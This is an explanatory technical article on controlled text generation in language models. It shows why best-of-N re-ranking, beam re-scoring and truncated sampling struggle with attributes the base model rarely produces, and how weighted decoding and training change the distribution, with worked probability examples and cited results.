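# Why re-ranking and re-scoring cannot guarantee attributes that a language model rarely produces, and what training changes

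## The base distribution and the ways of steering it

Controlled text generation is the task of getting a language model to produce text with a chosen property, such as a negative review, a story with a happy ending or a sentence that contains a given word. Practitioners usually start from a model already trained on a large body of text, called the base model. Many methods leave the base model unchanged and either draw several outputs and keep the best one, or adjust the model's probabilities during generation. Other methods train the model further.

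How well a method works depends heavily on how often the base model would produce text with the desired property on its own. Selecting and reweighting take little compute when the property is common, but when it is rare they take much more and sometimes fail.

### From next-token probabilities to whole texts

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the values are positive and add up to one. A sampling program picks a token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next position.

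The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write x for the prompt, y for the output with tokens y₁ to yₙ, and a for the base model's probabilities. Then

a(y | x) = a(y₁ | x) · a(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · a(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The base distribution is the set of probabilities a language model gives to all possible outputs for a given prompt. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 make a text with probability 0.009. Single texts nearly always have tiny probabilities, since even thirty tokens at 0.3 each come to about 2 in 10 quadrillion. The useful quantity is therefore the total probability of all the texts that have the wanted property.

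The prompt x appears in every factor of the product, so a different prompt gives a different distribution. *FUDGE* (2021), a paper on steering with classifiers, distinguishes three cases: the plain distribution over texts, the distribution given an input (such as a sentence to translate), and the distribution given a property that the model has no built-in way of taking into account. Rewording the prompt is the easiest kind of steering, and it replaces one base distribution with another.

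### Attribute, scorer and base rate

The attribute is the property wanted in the output. A scorer is any classifier, reward model or rule that rates how far a text has the attribute. A program can check for a required word exactly by searching for it, but a scorer for negative sentiment can be wrong. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) distinguishes the true relation between text and attribute from the classifier's estimate of it, and only a perfect estimate yields the intended texts. A threshold often turns the score into a yes-or-no test. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) accepted a story as having a happy ending only if a classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98.

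For a given prompt x, the base rate p is the probability that one sample from the base model has the attribute. It is the sum of a(y | x) over every text y that has the attribute.

The running example is a chat model that leans towards cheerful replies. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) worked with DialoGPT, which was trained on 147 million Reddit dialogues. They observed that its replies were positive by default, and suspected that this was because its developers had filtered toxic responses out of the data. In one test dialogue, a speaker mentions a Christmas tree and some colourful LED lights. The team drew ten replies from the unmodified model and kept the one their classifier rated most negative: "That sounds awesome. I'm going to get a couple of these and start decorating." Either none of the ten was negative, or the classifier failed to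 pick out one that was.

The team's overall results show the same lean as that one dialogue. They also tried PPLM, which shifts the model's internal activations during generation in the direction a classifier indicates. A separate classifier rated about 75% of the replies positive when the target was positive, but only about 52% negative when the target was negative.

DialoGPT is old and small, but later models lean the same way. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly -- Until It Does Not* (2025) put over 100 questions to GPT-4, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative wording. GPT-4 almost never gave a negative answer to the neutral and positive wordings, and rarely gave one to the negative wordings. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found model-written conversations significantly more positive than two collections of human chat, though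 less so for the reasoning models. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that prompting helps only up to a point. A persona that ought to answer worse than the average person moved the models' answers towards the human reference but never past it. These studies mostly measure average tone or average answers, so they do not give the base rate for a particular prompt, which can be very different.

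The share of positive continuations a model produces can vary widely with the prompt. In *DExperts* (2021), Liu, Sap and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt from GPT-2 Large, an earlier OpenAI model. A sentiment classifier labelled 99.08% of them positive for one set of prompts, 50.02% for another and 0.00% for a third. Liu and colleagues had sorted the prompts by the model's own behaviour, so these figures show the range across prompts but are a poor guide to a typical prompt. The 0.00% result also doesn't prove that positive continuations have zero probability. If one continuation in a thousand were positive, 25 draws would miss it more than 97% of the time.

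Kim and colleagues measured two low base rates. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, produced the string "amazing" in about 0.23% of unprompted 30-token texts. A GPT-2 model trained on short stories and prompted with an unhappy opening wrote a happy last sentence in 0.5% of its attempts.

### Three places to intervene

The simplest intervention is re-ranking, or best-of-N, in which the base model generates N complete outputs and the scorer then picks one. Beam re-scoring applies a similar idea to beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and drops the lowest-scoring ones at each step. It adds the scorer's rating to the model's own score before choosing which texts to keep. Neither procedure changes the model's probabilities. If no candidate has the attribute, the scorer can only pick the least bad one, as in the Christmas lights example.

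Weighted decoding intervenes earlier, at each token. It multiplies every next-token probability by a weight from a scorer and renormalises. An exponent or coefficient called the control strength sets how much the scorer counts relative to the base model. In *DExperts*, the weight comes from two other language models, one fine-tuned on text with the attribute and one on text with its opposite. A token's weight is the probability the first model gives it divided by the probability the second gives it, raised to the power of the control strength. This can push a reply in a direction that ten ordinary samples would not have taken. But the scorer has to rate unfinished text, so it may misjudge a word that looks negative in the third position but belongs to a friendly sentence.

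Training changes the model's probabilities directly. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights further with examples or rewards that favour the attribute. A lighter option is to freeze the weights and train a small added module called a residual adapter. With an adapter for negative replies, DialoGPT's answer to the Christmas message became "That sounds like the absolute most boring thing. EVER." The comparison with the cheerful reply is fair because Madotto and colleagues again picked the best of ten, and only the distribution had changed. Training requires data and computation in advance, usually again for each new attribute.

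### The tilted distribution

All three interventions can be compared with one ideal. Take the base probability of each complete text, multiply it by a weight w that depends on the scorer, and divide by whatever makes the results add up to one:

q(y | x) = a(y | x) · w(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ a(y | x) · w(x, y), summed over all texts y

This is the tilted distribution, and Z is its normalising constant. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) treats it as an application of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the scorer as the likelihood and Z as the evidence.

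The rarer an attribute is in the base distribution, the more weight it needs to become common. Suppose one in a hundred replies to the Christmas message is negative, and we give negative replies a weight of w and all others a weight of 1. The new share of negative replies is 0.01w / (0.01w + 0.99). A weight of 50 raises this share to about 34%, a weight of 9,801 raises it to 99%, and no finite weight raises it to 100%. If half the replies were negative to begin with, a weight of 99 would be enough to reach 99%.

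To say how far such a change moves the model, researchers use the KL divergence. For two distributions q and a it is

KL(q ‖ a) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / a(y) )

that is, the average over samples from q of the logarithm of how much likelier q makes them than a does. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if q and a trade places.

The KL divergence also explains why the tilted distribution is the natural ideal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of fine-tuning, aims to raise the average reward r minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) rederives the known result that the best distribution for this objective is the tilted one with the weight exp(r/β). Training and selection therefore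 aim for the same distribution, though neither necessarily reaches it. The derivation assumes rewards between −R and R, so tilting can raise one text's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of exp(2R/β). For a fixed β, this limits how common a rare attribute can become.

In the yes-or-no case the weight is 1 for texts with the attribute and 0 for the rest. Z is then the base rate p, and the formula becomes

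g(y | x) = a(y | x) / p if y has the attribute, and 0 if it does not

This is the base distribution conditioned on the attribute. It gives texts without the attribute zero probability and scales up the rest by the same factor, g(y)/a(y) = 1/p, so the divergence KL(g ‖ a) is −log p. In natural logarithms, that is 0.69 for a base rate of one half, 5.3 for the happy endings and 6.1 for "amazing".

Kim and colleagues prove something stronger. For any distribution r whose outputs all have the attribute,

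KL(r ‖ a) = KL(r ‖ g) + KL(g ‖ a) = KL(r ‖ g) − log p

Because KL(r ‖ g) cannot be negative, any distribution that always has the attribute must diverge from the base model by at least −log p, whether it is reached by training or by any other means. This minimum grows as the attribute becomes rarer. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) covers the more general case of requirements on averages. The closest distribution that meets them is unique, and reweighting the base model with exponential weights can approximate it as precisely as desired.

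Defining g does not give us a way to sample from it. Sampling token by token requires the probability, for each candidate token, that the base model's text will have the attribute if that token is chosen. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) points out that computing this probability requires a sum over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length.

### Zero probability and small probability

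The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. Tilting cannot enlarge the support, because if a(y | x) is zero, then a(y | x) · w is zero for every finite weight w. Re-ranking cannot enlarge it either, since a text with probability zero never appears among the candidates.

In practice a softmax almost never produces an exact zero, because e raised to any finite power is positive. Every sequence of tokens from the vocabulary therefore keeps some probability, including the rudest reply to the Christmas message. Fine-tuning cannot fully eliminate a text either, because the fine-tuned model still uses a softmax.

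Probabilities of exactly zero mostly come from the sampling program. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens at each step; nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Both are meant to keep out incoherent text. Liu and colleagues truncate the base model's list in this way before they apply their weights, so a token outside the list cannot be chosen, however strongly the scorer favours it. Madotto and colleagues drew their ten candidates with k = 10, which ruled out any reply whose first word the model ranked eleventh or lower. Without truncation, the obstacle is a small probability, and the questions are how much computation steering takes and how reliably it works.

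### What "guarantee" can mean

A strict guarantee means that every output has the attribute. This is easy to achieve if it is the only requirement, and it may be of little use. For example, a program that answers every message with "I hate it" is always negative. The guarantee also holds only for the attribute as the test defines it, so if the classifier labels sarcasm as praise, sarcastic outputs can satisfy a guarantee of praise.

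A weaker guarantee is that most outputs have the attribute, or that some average stays within a limit. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, cap expected harm across prompts and replies. Such a cap allows individual harmful replies, and it can be met overall even if replies to one kind of prompt are very harmful. For some purposes, the user wants only a certain share of outputs to have an attribute. Khalifa and colleagues give the example of a model whose texts should all be about sport, with half of them mentioning a female character.

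In the most demanding sense, every output must have the attribute and the text must otherwise stay as the base model would write it. The conditioned distribution g meets this standard because it leaves the relative odds of acceptable texts unchanged. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a base model gives the statement that potatoes were first cultivated in South America 100 times the probability of the same statement about Africa. If both sentences pass the test, the ratio under g is still 100. Drawing from the base model until a sample passes produces exactly this distribution, but it takes an average of 1/p draws per text, or about 435 for "amazing".

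## Choosing from a finite list of candidates: best-of-N and beam re-scoring

### Best-of-N step by step

Best-of-N draws N complete, independent samples from the base model and returns the one that the scorer rates highest. Unlike drawing until a sample passes, this method fixes the number of samples in advance.

The scorer plays no part until the list is complete, so success depends on whether the list contains an output with the attribute. A single sample lacks the attribute with probability 1 − p. Because the samples are independent, all N lack it with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one has it is

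P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Setting this to 95% and solving for N gives N = log 0.05 / log(1 − p). For small p that is about 3/p, because log 0.05 is close to −3 and log(1 − p) is close to −p. Halving the base rate therefore roughly doubles the number of candidates needed.

| Base rate p | Chance of success with N = 10 | N for 95% | N for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97.2% | 9 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 299 | 459 |
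| 0.005 | 4.9% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.0023 | 2.3% | 1,301 | 2,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Kim and colleagues measured the rates of 0.005 for happy endings and 0.0023 for the word "amazing". The rate of 0.01 for negative replies to the Christmas message is the earlier assumption. Madotto and colleagues drew ten candidates, and at a rate of 0.01, a list of that size would contain no negative reply about nine times in ten.

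Best-of-N is a sensible method that takes little compute when the base rate is 0.3. If the base rate is one in 100,000, the program has to generate and score about 300,000 complete outputs to return one.

Failure also remains possible however large N is, because (1 − p)^N is above zero for every finite N. At p = 0.0023 and N = 1,301, one request in twenty fails. Every additional 1,301 candidates divide the failure rate by another twenty, so reducing it to one in a million takes about 6,000 candidates per request.

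Sampling until success avoids these failures but has no time limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues call this procedure rewind-and-repeat in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). The number of draws varies widely around its average of 1/p. The chance of needing more than N draws is (1 − p)^N, which is also the failure rate of best-of-N. For "amazing", one request in twenty needs more than 1,301 draws, and one in a million needs more than about 6,000. Most real services must cap the number of draws, and with a cap some requests will still fail.

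Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, write that if good responses are rare in the model's own distribution, "search alone cannot recover them". This is a fair description of the list sizes people use. Lin and Zhang test best-of-N with 64 candidates, which would find an attribute with a base rate of 0.01 about 47% of the time and one with a base rate of 0.001 about 6% of the time. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since 300,000 draws would usually recover an output with a base rate of one in 100,000.

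Their results also show that 64 candidates can help a lot when the base model is often right. Best-of-64 raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, from 84.0% to 92.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 44.1% to 52.5% on the harder MMLU-Pro. Theorists also assume a base model that can already produce good answers. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) assumes one that can produce high-reward responses by chance, and Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, assume one that is already "fairly good".

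### How far best-of-N can move the base distribution

Beirami and colleagues derive the distribution of the outputs that best-of-N returns, for the case where no two outputs have the same score. Write b(y) for the probability that best-of-N returns y. This happens when all N candidates score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself, so

b(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Here F(y) is the probability that one sample from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

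One of their examples is a model with only three possible outputs, whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. With two candidates, best-of-N returns the worst output with probability 0.3² = 0.09, the middle one with probability 0.9² − 0.3² = 0.72, and the best one with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With ten candidates, the probability of returning the best output rises to about 0.65.

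A text has only N chances to get onto the list, so b(y) can never exceed N times the base probability of y. A similar limit holds for the distribution as a whole. Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL(b ‖ a) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

In natural logarithms the right-hand side is 1.40 for N = 10, 3.62 for N = 100 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many earlier papers treated it as exact. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, best-of-N returns the better one nearly every time when N is large. As N grows, the divergence therefore approaches log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when every output has a tiny probability and N is not too large, as with most long texts.

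By the minimum derived in the first section, always producing "amazing" requires a divergence of at least 6.07, and the bound for best-of-N doesn't reach that value until N is about 1,180. With fewer candidates, no scorer could make best-of-N produce the word every time. Even above that number, best-of-N can't guarantee the word, because there is still a (1 − p)^N chance that none of the candidates contains it.

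Increasing N can also appear to have no effect over a wide range. Beirami and colleagues compute the divergence for a model with five outputs, where the best output has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence levels off early, once best-of-N nearly always returns the second-best output. It rises again only at around N = 10,000, when the best output starts to appear. Someone who compared N = 50 with N = 500 might wrongly conclude that more candidates would not help.

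Staying close to the base distribution also largely protects the model's other abilities, such as fluency and factual knowledge. If the base model writes gibberish once in a million replies, best-of-10 will return gibberish at most once in 100,000 replies, even if the scorer mistakenly gives it the top rating. This protection weakens as N grows, so scorer errors do more harm in longer lists.

Selection can also achieve a high win rate without producing the attribute. The win rate is how often the chosen output scores higher than a single fresh sample from the base model. Beirami and colleagues show that for best-of-N it is at most N/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best and N of them are best-of-N candidates. The win rate is close to this limit when ties are rare, so with ten candidates it can reach about 91%. If all ten replies are cheerful, choosing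 the least cheerful one still gives a cheerful reply, even though it beats a random reply about 91% of the time.

In the examples that Beirami and colleagues worked out, best-of-N has a higher win rate than sampling until success for the same divergence from the original model. Sampling until success raises the score more for the same computation. A user who cares most about preserving the model's other abilities might therefore choose best-of-N, while one who needs the attribute with the least computation might choose sampling until success.

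### Base rates differ between prompts

The calculations so far apply to a single prompt. Developers often know only the average base rate over many prompts, and using that average in the formula gives much too optimistic results.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, provide the largest set of measurements. They tested language models on five tasks: two sets of maths word problems, formal proofs, programming contests and real software bugs. They drew 10,000 samples per problem for most tasks, but 250 for the software bugs, where each attempt is long and uses a lot of compute. They counted the problems with at least one correct sample. An answer key or an automatic test identified the correct samples, so the counts exclude any errors a scorer would make.

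The table compares three of their results with the results expected if every problem had the same base rate. The last column is calculated from 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Model and task | Solved with one sample | Samples per problem | Solved by at least one sample | Expected if all base rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | about 86% |
| Pythia-160M, maths (MATH) | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | over 99.9% |
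| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | over 99.9% |

The gap arises because easy prompts account for most of the average. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts have a base rate of 0.3 and the other ten have a base rate of 0.0001. Lists of 100 candidates fail on nearly 10% of these prompts, although a calculation from the average base rate of about 0.27 predicts practically no failures. The easy prompts almost always succeed within about 20 draws, and after that nearly every failure comes from the ten hard ones. Even with 10,000 candidates per prompt, the failure rate is 3.7%.

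Brown and colleagues saw a milder version of this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH. The model solved 82.9% of the problems at least once with 100 samples, and 98.44% (126 of 128) with 10,000. Some of the last failures in such tests may not be caused by the model. On the easier set of maths problems, a larger Llama model fell short of 100% because the answer key for one problem was wrong.

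In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the overall pattern. They reanalysed the data from the Pythia models on the 128 MATH problems. For each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of samples, N, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate across all problems fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law. More precisely, the negative logarithm of the average success rate was proportional to N^(−b) for some constant b. When failures are already rare, this quantity is nearly equal to the failure rate, so taking ten times as many samples cuts failures to about a tenth if b = 1, but only to about half if b = 0.3.

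The constant b depends on how many prompts have base rates close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of base rates near zero behaves like p^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only then. If the base rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1. If they are concentrated near zero, b is smaller and extra samples help less. If every prompt has a base rate above some minimum, failures eventually fall exponentially rather than as a power law.

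It is uncertain how well these curves apply to attributes such as tone. The arithmetic is the same for any attribute, but the spread of base rates may differ. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the power law arises partly because researchers deliberately build benchmarks from problems of varied difficulty. But the sentiment results of Liu and colleagues show that the base rate for tone can also differ widely between prompts.

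Repeated sampling can be economical when base rates are moderate. In the software-bug test, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of the bugs for about $11 in total at 2024 prices. A single attempt per bug solved 24.00% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.70% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brown and colleagues also compared the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models at equal computation. On the maths and proof tasks, many samples from the small model solved more problems than fewer samples from the large one. On programming contests, the large model was almost always the better use of computation. A plausible reason is that the small model produced correct programs so rarely that a better distribution helped more than extra samples.

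### Estimating very small base rates

Rare outputs are hard to measure for the same reason they are hard to obtain. If n draws produce no success, the base rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate all n draws would fail one time in twenty. The 95% column of the first table uses the same relation to get the number of draws from the base rate.

Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on programming-contest problems, and none of the models solved any problem in 10,000 samples per problem. For any one problem and model, the base rate is therefore below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence, but it may not be zero. The team suspects that these models saw less code in training than the others.

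When there are some successes, a team will often want to know how well a shorter list would do. Suppose that C of N samples were correct and the team wants the chance that a list of k would contain a correct one. Substituting C/N for p in the formula gives a value that is too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. Brown and colleagues use a standard alternative without this bias:

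1 − (number of ways to choose k samples from the N − C incorrect ones) / (number of ways to choose k samples from all N)

This is the share of all lists of k samples, drawn from the N samples, that contain at least one correct answer. With one success in 100 samples and k = 10, it gives 10%, while the substitution gives 9.6%. With no successes, it gives zero for every k, so it can't distinguish a base rate of one in a million from one in a trillion.

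Schaeffer and colleagues partly avoid this problem by analyzing many prompts together. With 10,000 samples per prompt, they can't measure a base rate below one in 10,000, but they can count the prompts that produced no successes. They choose a family of distributions for the base rates and fit its parameters to both the measured rates and the number of prompts with no successes. They then use the fitted distribution to predict how failures will decrease as N grows.

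On synthetic data with a known exponent b, the method's relative error was about a tenth of that of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the observed success rates on logarithmic axes. The method needed between 100 and 10,000 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. On the real maths data, with all the samples available, the two methods roughly agreed. The method estimates how many hard prompts there are, but not the base rate of any particular one, and its predictions below the measurable range still depend on the chosen family of distributions.

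Multiplying the token probabilities of a specific text gives its exact probability without sampling, even if that probability is one in a trillion. Adding the probabilities of several known texts with the attribute gives a minimum for p. This works well when only a few wordings have the attribute, as with a short factual answer, but badly for negative replies, because thousands of wordings qualify and most of the probability may lie in ones nobody checked.

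### How beam search loses a prefix

Beam search instead builds its list of candidates from K partial texts, where K is the beam size. In the standard procedure, as described in *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), the program extends each partial text at every step with the K most likely next tokens, which gives K × K longer texts. It scores each one by the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, keeps the K highest-scoring texts and permanently discards the rest.

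Here is an invented example with three-word replies to the Christmas message and a beam size of 2. The numbers are the probabilities of the partial replies.

| Step | Likeliest partial replies | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That (0.50), I (0.30), How (0.12), Nice (0.08) | That, I |
| 2 | That sounds (0.40), I love (0.21), I want (0.06), That is (0.05) | That sounds, I love |
| 3 | That sounds awesome (0.20), That sounds lovely (0.12), I love it (0.105), I love lights (0.084) | That sounds awesome, That sounds lovely |

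Suppose that in this model "very" follows "How" with probability 0.95, and "dull" follows "How very" with probability 0.95. The reply "How very dull" then has a probability of 0.12 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.108. This is higher than the probability of "I love it", which the search kept until the last step. But the search dropped "How" at the first step, so the negative reply never reaches the scorer, which can only choose between "awesome" and "lovely".

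Ordinary sampling would do better here, since ten independent samples would include "How very dull" about 68% of the time. Beam search is deterministic, so running it again gives the same two replies. A beam size of 3 would work in this example, because "How", "How very" and "How very dull" would each rank third. In a real model, with thousands of tokens and much longer replies, a prefix that leads to a rare attribute may rank far lower.

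### Re-ranking a finished beam and scoring inside the search

A scorer can rate the complete texts in the final beam or partial texts during the search. In the example, rating the complete texts comes too late because the search has already dropped "How". Rating partial texts could keep "How" in the beam, but the scorer's contribution would have to exceed the difference in log probability between "I" and "How", which is log(0.30/0.12), or about 0.92. "How" alone hardly signals a negative reply, since it could equally begin "How lovely", so the scorer would have to predict how the base model was likely to continue.

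Some scores can only be computed for complete text. In *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Li and Jurafsky, 2016), one part of the score is the probability of the source sentence given the translation, which a second model computes from the finished translation. Li and Jurafsky therefore generated candidates with an ordinary translation model and re-ranked them by adding the second model's log probability.

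*Context-aware Decoder for Neural Machine Translation using a Target-side Document-Level Language Model* (Sugiyama and Yoshinaga, 2020) compares re-ranking finished translations with using the same score during beam search. The task was translating film subtitles from English to Russian, and the score came from a language model that rated how well each sentence fitted the ones before it. The translator alone had a BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation, from 0 to 100) of 32.36. Re-ranking a finished beam of 20 raised this to 32.93, while adding the score inside a beam search lowered it slightly to 32.27.

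They had expected scoring inside the search to explore more varied sentences with the same beam size. The score for a single word could become so large that it outweighed the translation model and spoiled the sentence, so they had to smooth the probabilities. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the search with scoring inside it used a beam size of only 4. It was also about three times as fast. The test measured general translation quality, where good candidates are common, so it can't show which approach finds rare attributes more often.

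Re-ranking can only choose from the candidates in a finished beam, so its accuracy is limited by how often the beam contains a correct one. *Improving Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog* (Einolghozati, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) reports this limit for a model that converts requests to a voice assistant into structured commands. The top candidate from a beam of five was correct for 81.21% of requests, and re-ranking the five raised this to 84.26%. A perfect re-ranker would have reached 93.20%, because the beam contained no correct command for the other 6.80% of requests.

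Their re-ranker achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement, so on this task the scorer was a weaker part than the candidate list. This is expected when the base model is usually right and the correct answer is seldom far down the list. For a rare attribute, most failures instead occur because the list contains no suitable candidate.

### Near-duplicates in beam lists

Increasing the beam size often adds many candidates but little variety. Li and Jurafsky used a beam size of 200 and collected about 2,500 finished translations per sentence, because the program moved each finished translation to a list and continued with another unfinished one. Most of these translations differed only in punctuation or word endings.

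In the small tree, "That sounds" had such a high probability that both of its continuations scored higher than everything else, so the final list contained two versions of one reply. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky found the same with a chat model they trained on film dialogue. For one line, the beam contained several copies of a sentence about not being together forever, with small changes, such as "gonna" for "going to", that don't make it more cheerful or less dull.

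Their remedy is to penalize siblings, which are extensions of the same partial text. The program ranks the extensions of each partial text by probability and lowers each score by γ times the rank, where γ is a constant. In the tree, a γ of 0.2 would be enough to replace "That sounds lovely" with "I love it" in the final list. It would not bring back "How very dull". The first words are all siblings, so the penalty leaves their order unchanged and "How" still comes third.

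The penalty helped most when re-ranking followed. For replies longer than 16 words, it raised BLEU from 1.17 to 1.68 with re-ranking and from 0.89 to 1.06 without. For replies of up to six words, the gain with re-ranking was smaller, from 2.52 to 2.75, and Li and colleagues suspect that the beam for short replies is already varied enough. All these scores are extremely low, which is normal for conversation because a good reply may share no words with the reference. Human judgments are better evidence. In a comparison of 200 pairs, judges preferred a version that adjusts γ to each input 62% of the time and standard beam search 16% of the time.

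### The same cut-off in top-k and nucleus sampling

Top-k and nucleus sampling can remove a prefix, as beam search can, although they rank single tokens instead of whole partial texts. In the example, top-k sampling with k = 2 allows only "That" and "I" as first words. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 has the same effect, because these two words have a combined probability of 0.80. Under either setting, the base rate of "How very dull" falls from 10.8% to zero.

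More sampling doesn't help when p, the probability that a sample has the attribute, is zero. The chance of at least one success in N samples, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is then zero for every N, and a program that samples until it succeeds never stops. Brown and colleagues note that unlimited sampling solves every problem if the model gives every possible sequence a probability above zero. The softmax meets this condition, but truncation violates it by setting some probabilities to zero.

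The losses also compound over the length of a text. If nucleus sampling keeps exactly 95% of the probability at each step, a 30-token text drawn from the model without truncation has a 0.95^30, or about 21%, chance of containing only allowed tokens. The other 79% of the model's probability lies on texts that truncated sampling can never produce. Some of those texts are garbled, but others are only unusual, and a rare attribute may depend on an unusual word.

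Truncation can also raise a base rate. It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, so in the example "That" rises from 0.50 to 0.625, and attributes that mostly follow from common words become more common. For an attribute that depends on uncommon words, a developer can turn truncation off and use the scorer to reject the garbled candidates.

Another option is to raise the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 2 raises the probability of "How" as the first word from 12% to about 18% and excludes no words. It also makes nonsensical words more likely, so more of the candidates are useless and there are more chances for the scorer to rate bad text too highly. It is worth checking whether the sampling settings have ruled out an output before concluding that the model can't produce it.

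## Reweighting one token at a time

Re-ranking and beam search both fail when the words that lead to the attribute never appear among the candidates. Weighted decoding adjusts the next-token probabilities before each token is sampled, so it can make an unlikely word more likely to be chosen.

### Bayes' rule for the next token

Suppose the base model has written the tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁ and the program must now choose yₜ. Write s for the event that the finished text has the attribute. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each next token on the condition that s will happen:

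P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, s) = a(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) · V(y₁…yₜ) / V(y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here V is the probability that the text will have the attribute if the base model continues from the given tokens. The divisor is the same for every candidate token, so a program can leave it out and renormalise. V is an example of a value function, which gives the expected final weight of a partial text if the base model completes it. For a yes-or-no attribute, the final weight is 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability that the text will have the attribute.

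In the invented example from the previous section, beam search dropped "How" at the first step and lost the reply "How very dull". Suppose 90% of the base model's replies beginning with "How" are negative, as are 2% of those beginning with "I", 1% of those beginning with "That" and none beginning with "Nice".

| First word | Base probability | Chance of a negative reply | Product | New probability |
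|---|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 4% |
| I | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 5% |
| How | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.108 | 91% |
| Nice | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The products add up to 0.119, which is the base rate of negative replies to this prompt. "How" rises from 12% to 91% although the word is not negative, because V depends on what usually follows it. *FUDGE* gives a real example from a task of writing about space, with a list of topic words as the target. "Ship" was not on the list, but the output mentioned a "mysterious ship" because that phrase leads easily to "Earth", which was on the list.

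### Why a low base rate alone is no barrier

To get the probability of a whole text under this procedure, multiply the formula over all n steps. Each V in a numerator cancels the same V in the next denominator, which leaves

a(y) · V(y₁…yₙ) / V(start)

V is 1 for a finished text with the attribute, 0 for one without it, and the base rate p at the start. The resulting probability of a text y is a(y)/p if y has the attribute and zero otherwise, which is the conditioned distribution g from the first section. With an exact value function, every output has the attribute, and texts with the attribute keep their relative odds. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, state this result for any non-negative weight on finished texts.

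Reweighting one token at a time can take much less computation than drawing whole texts. If a task has 20 steps and the base model picks the one right token with probability 1/2 at each step, the base rate is 1/2²⁰, so drawing whole texts until one passes takes about a million tries on average. With exact values, the program rejects a wrong token as soon as it appears, because V drops to zero. It then needs an average of two token draws per step, or 40 in total.

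Rohatgi and colleagues explain the difference through coverage, which describes how much probability the base model gives to the wanted outputs. They measure it by the largest ratio of target probability to base probability, so a high number means poor coverage. In this example the ratio is 2²⁰ for whole texts and 2 for single tokens, and the token-level ratio is never larger than the sequence-level ratio. The work of rejecting whole texts grows with the sequence-level ratio, while the work of guided sampling grows with the token-level ratio times the length.

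The two ratios can also be equal. If the attribute depends entirely on a first word with a probability of one in a million, both ratios are a million, and sampling first words until that one comes up takes as many tries on average as sampling whole texts until one has the attribute. A program that computes V for every word in the vocabulary can still choose the word immediately.

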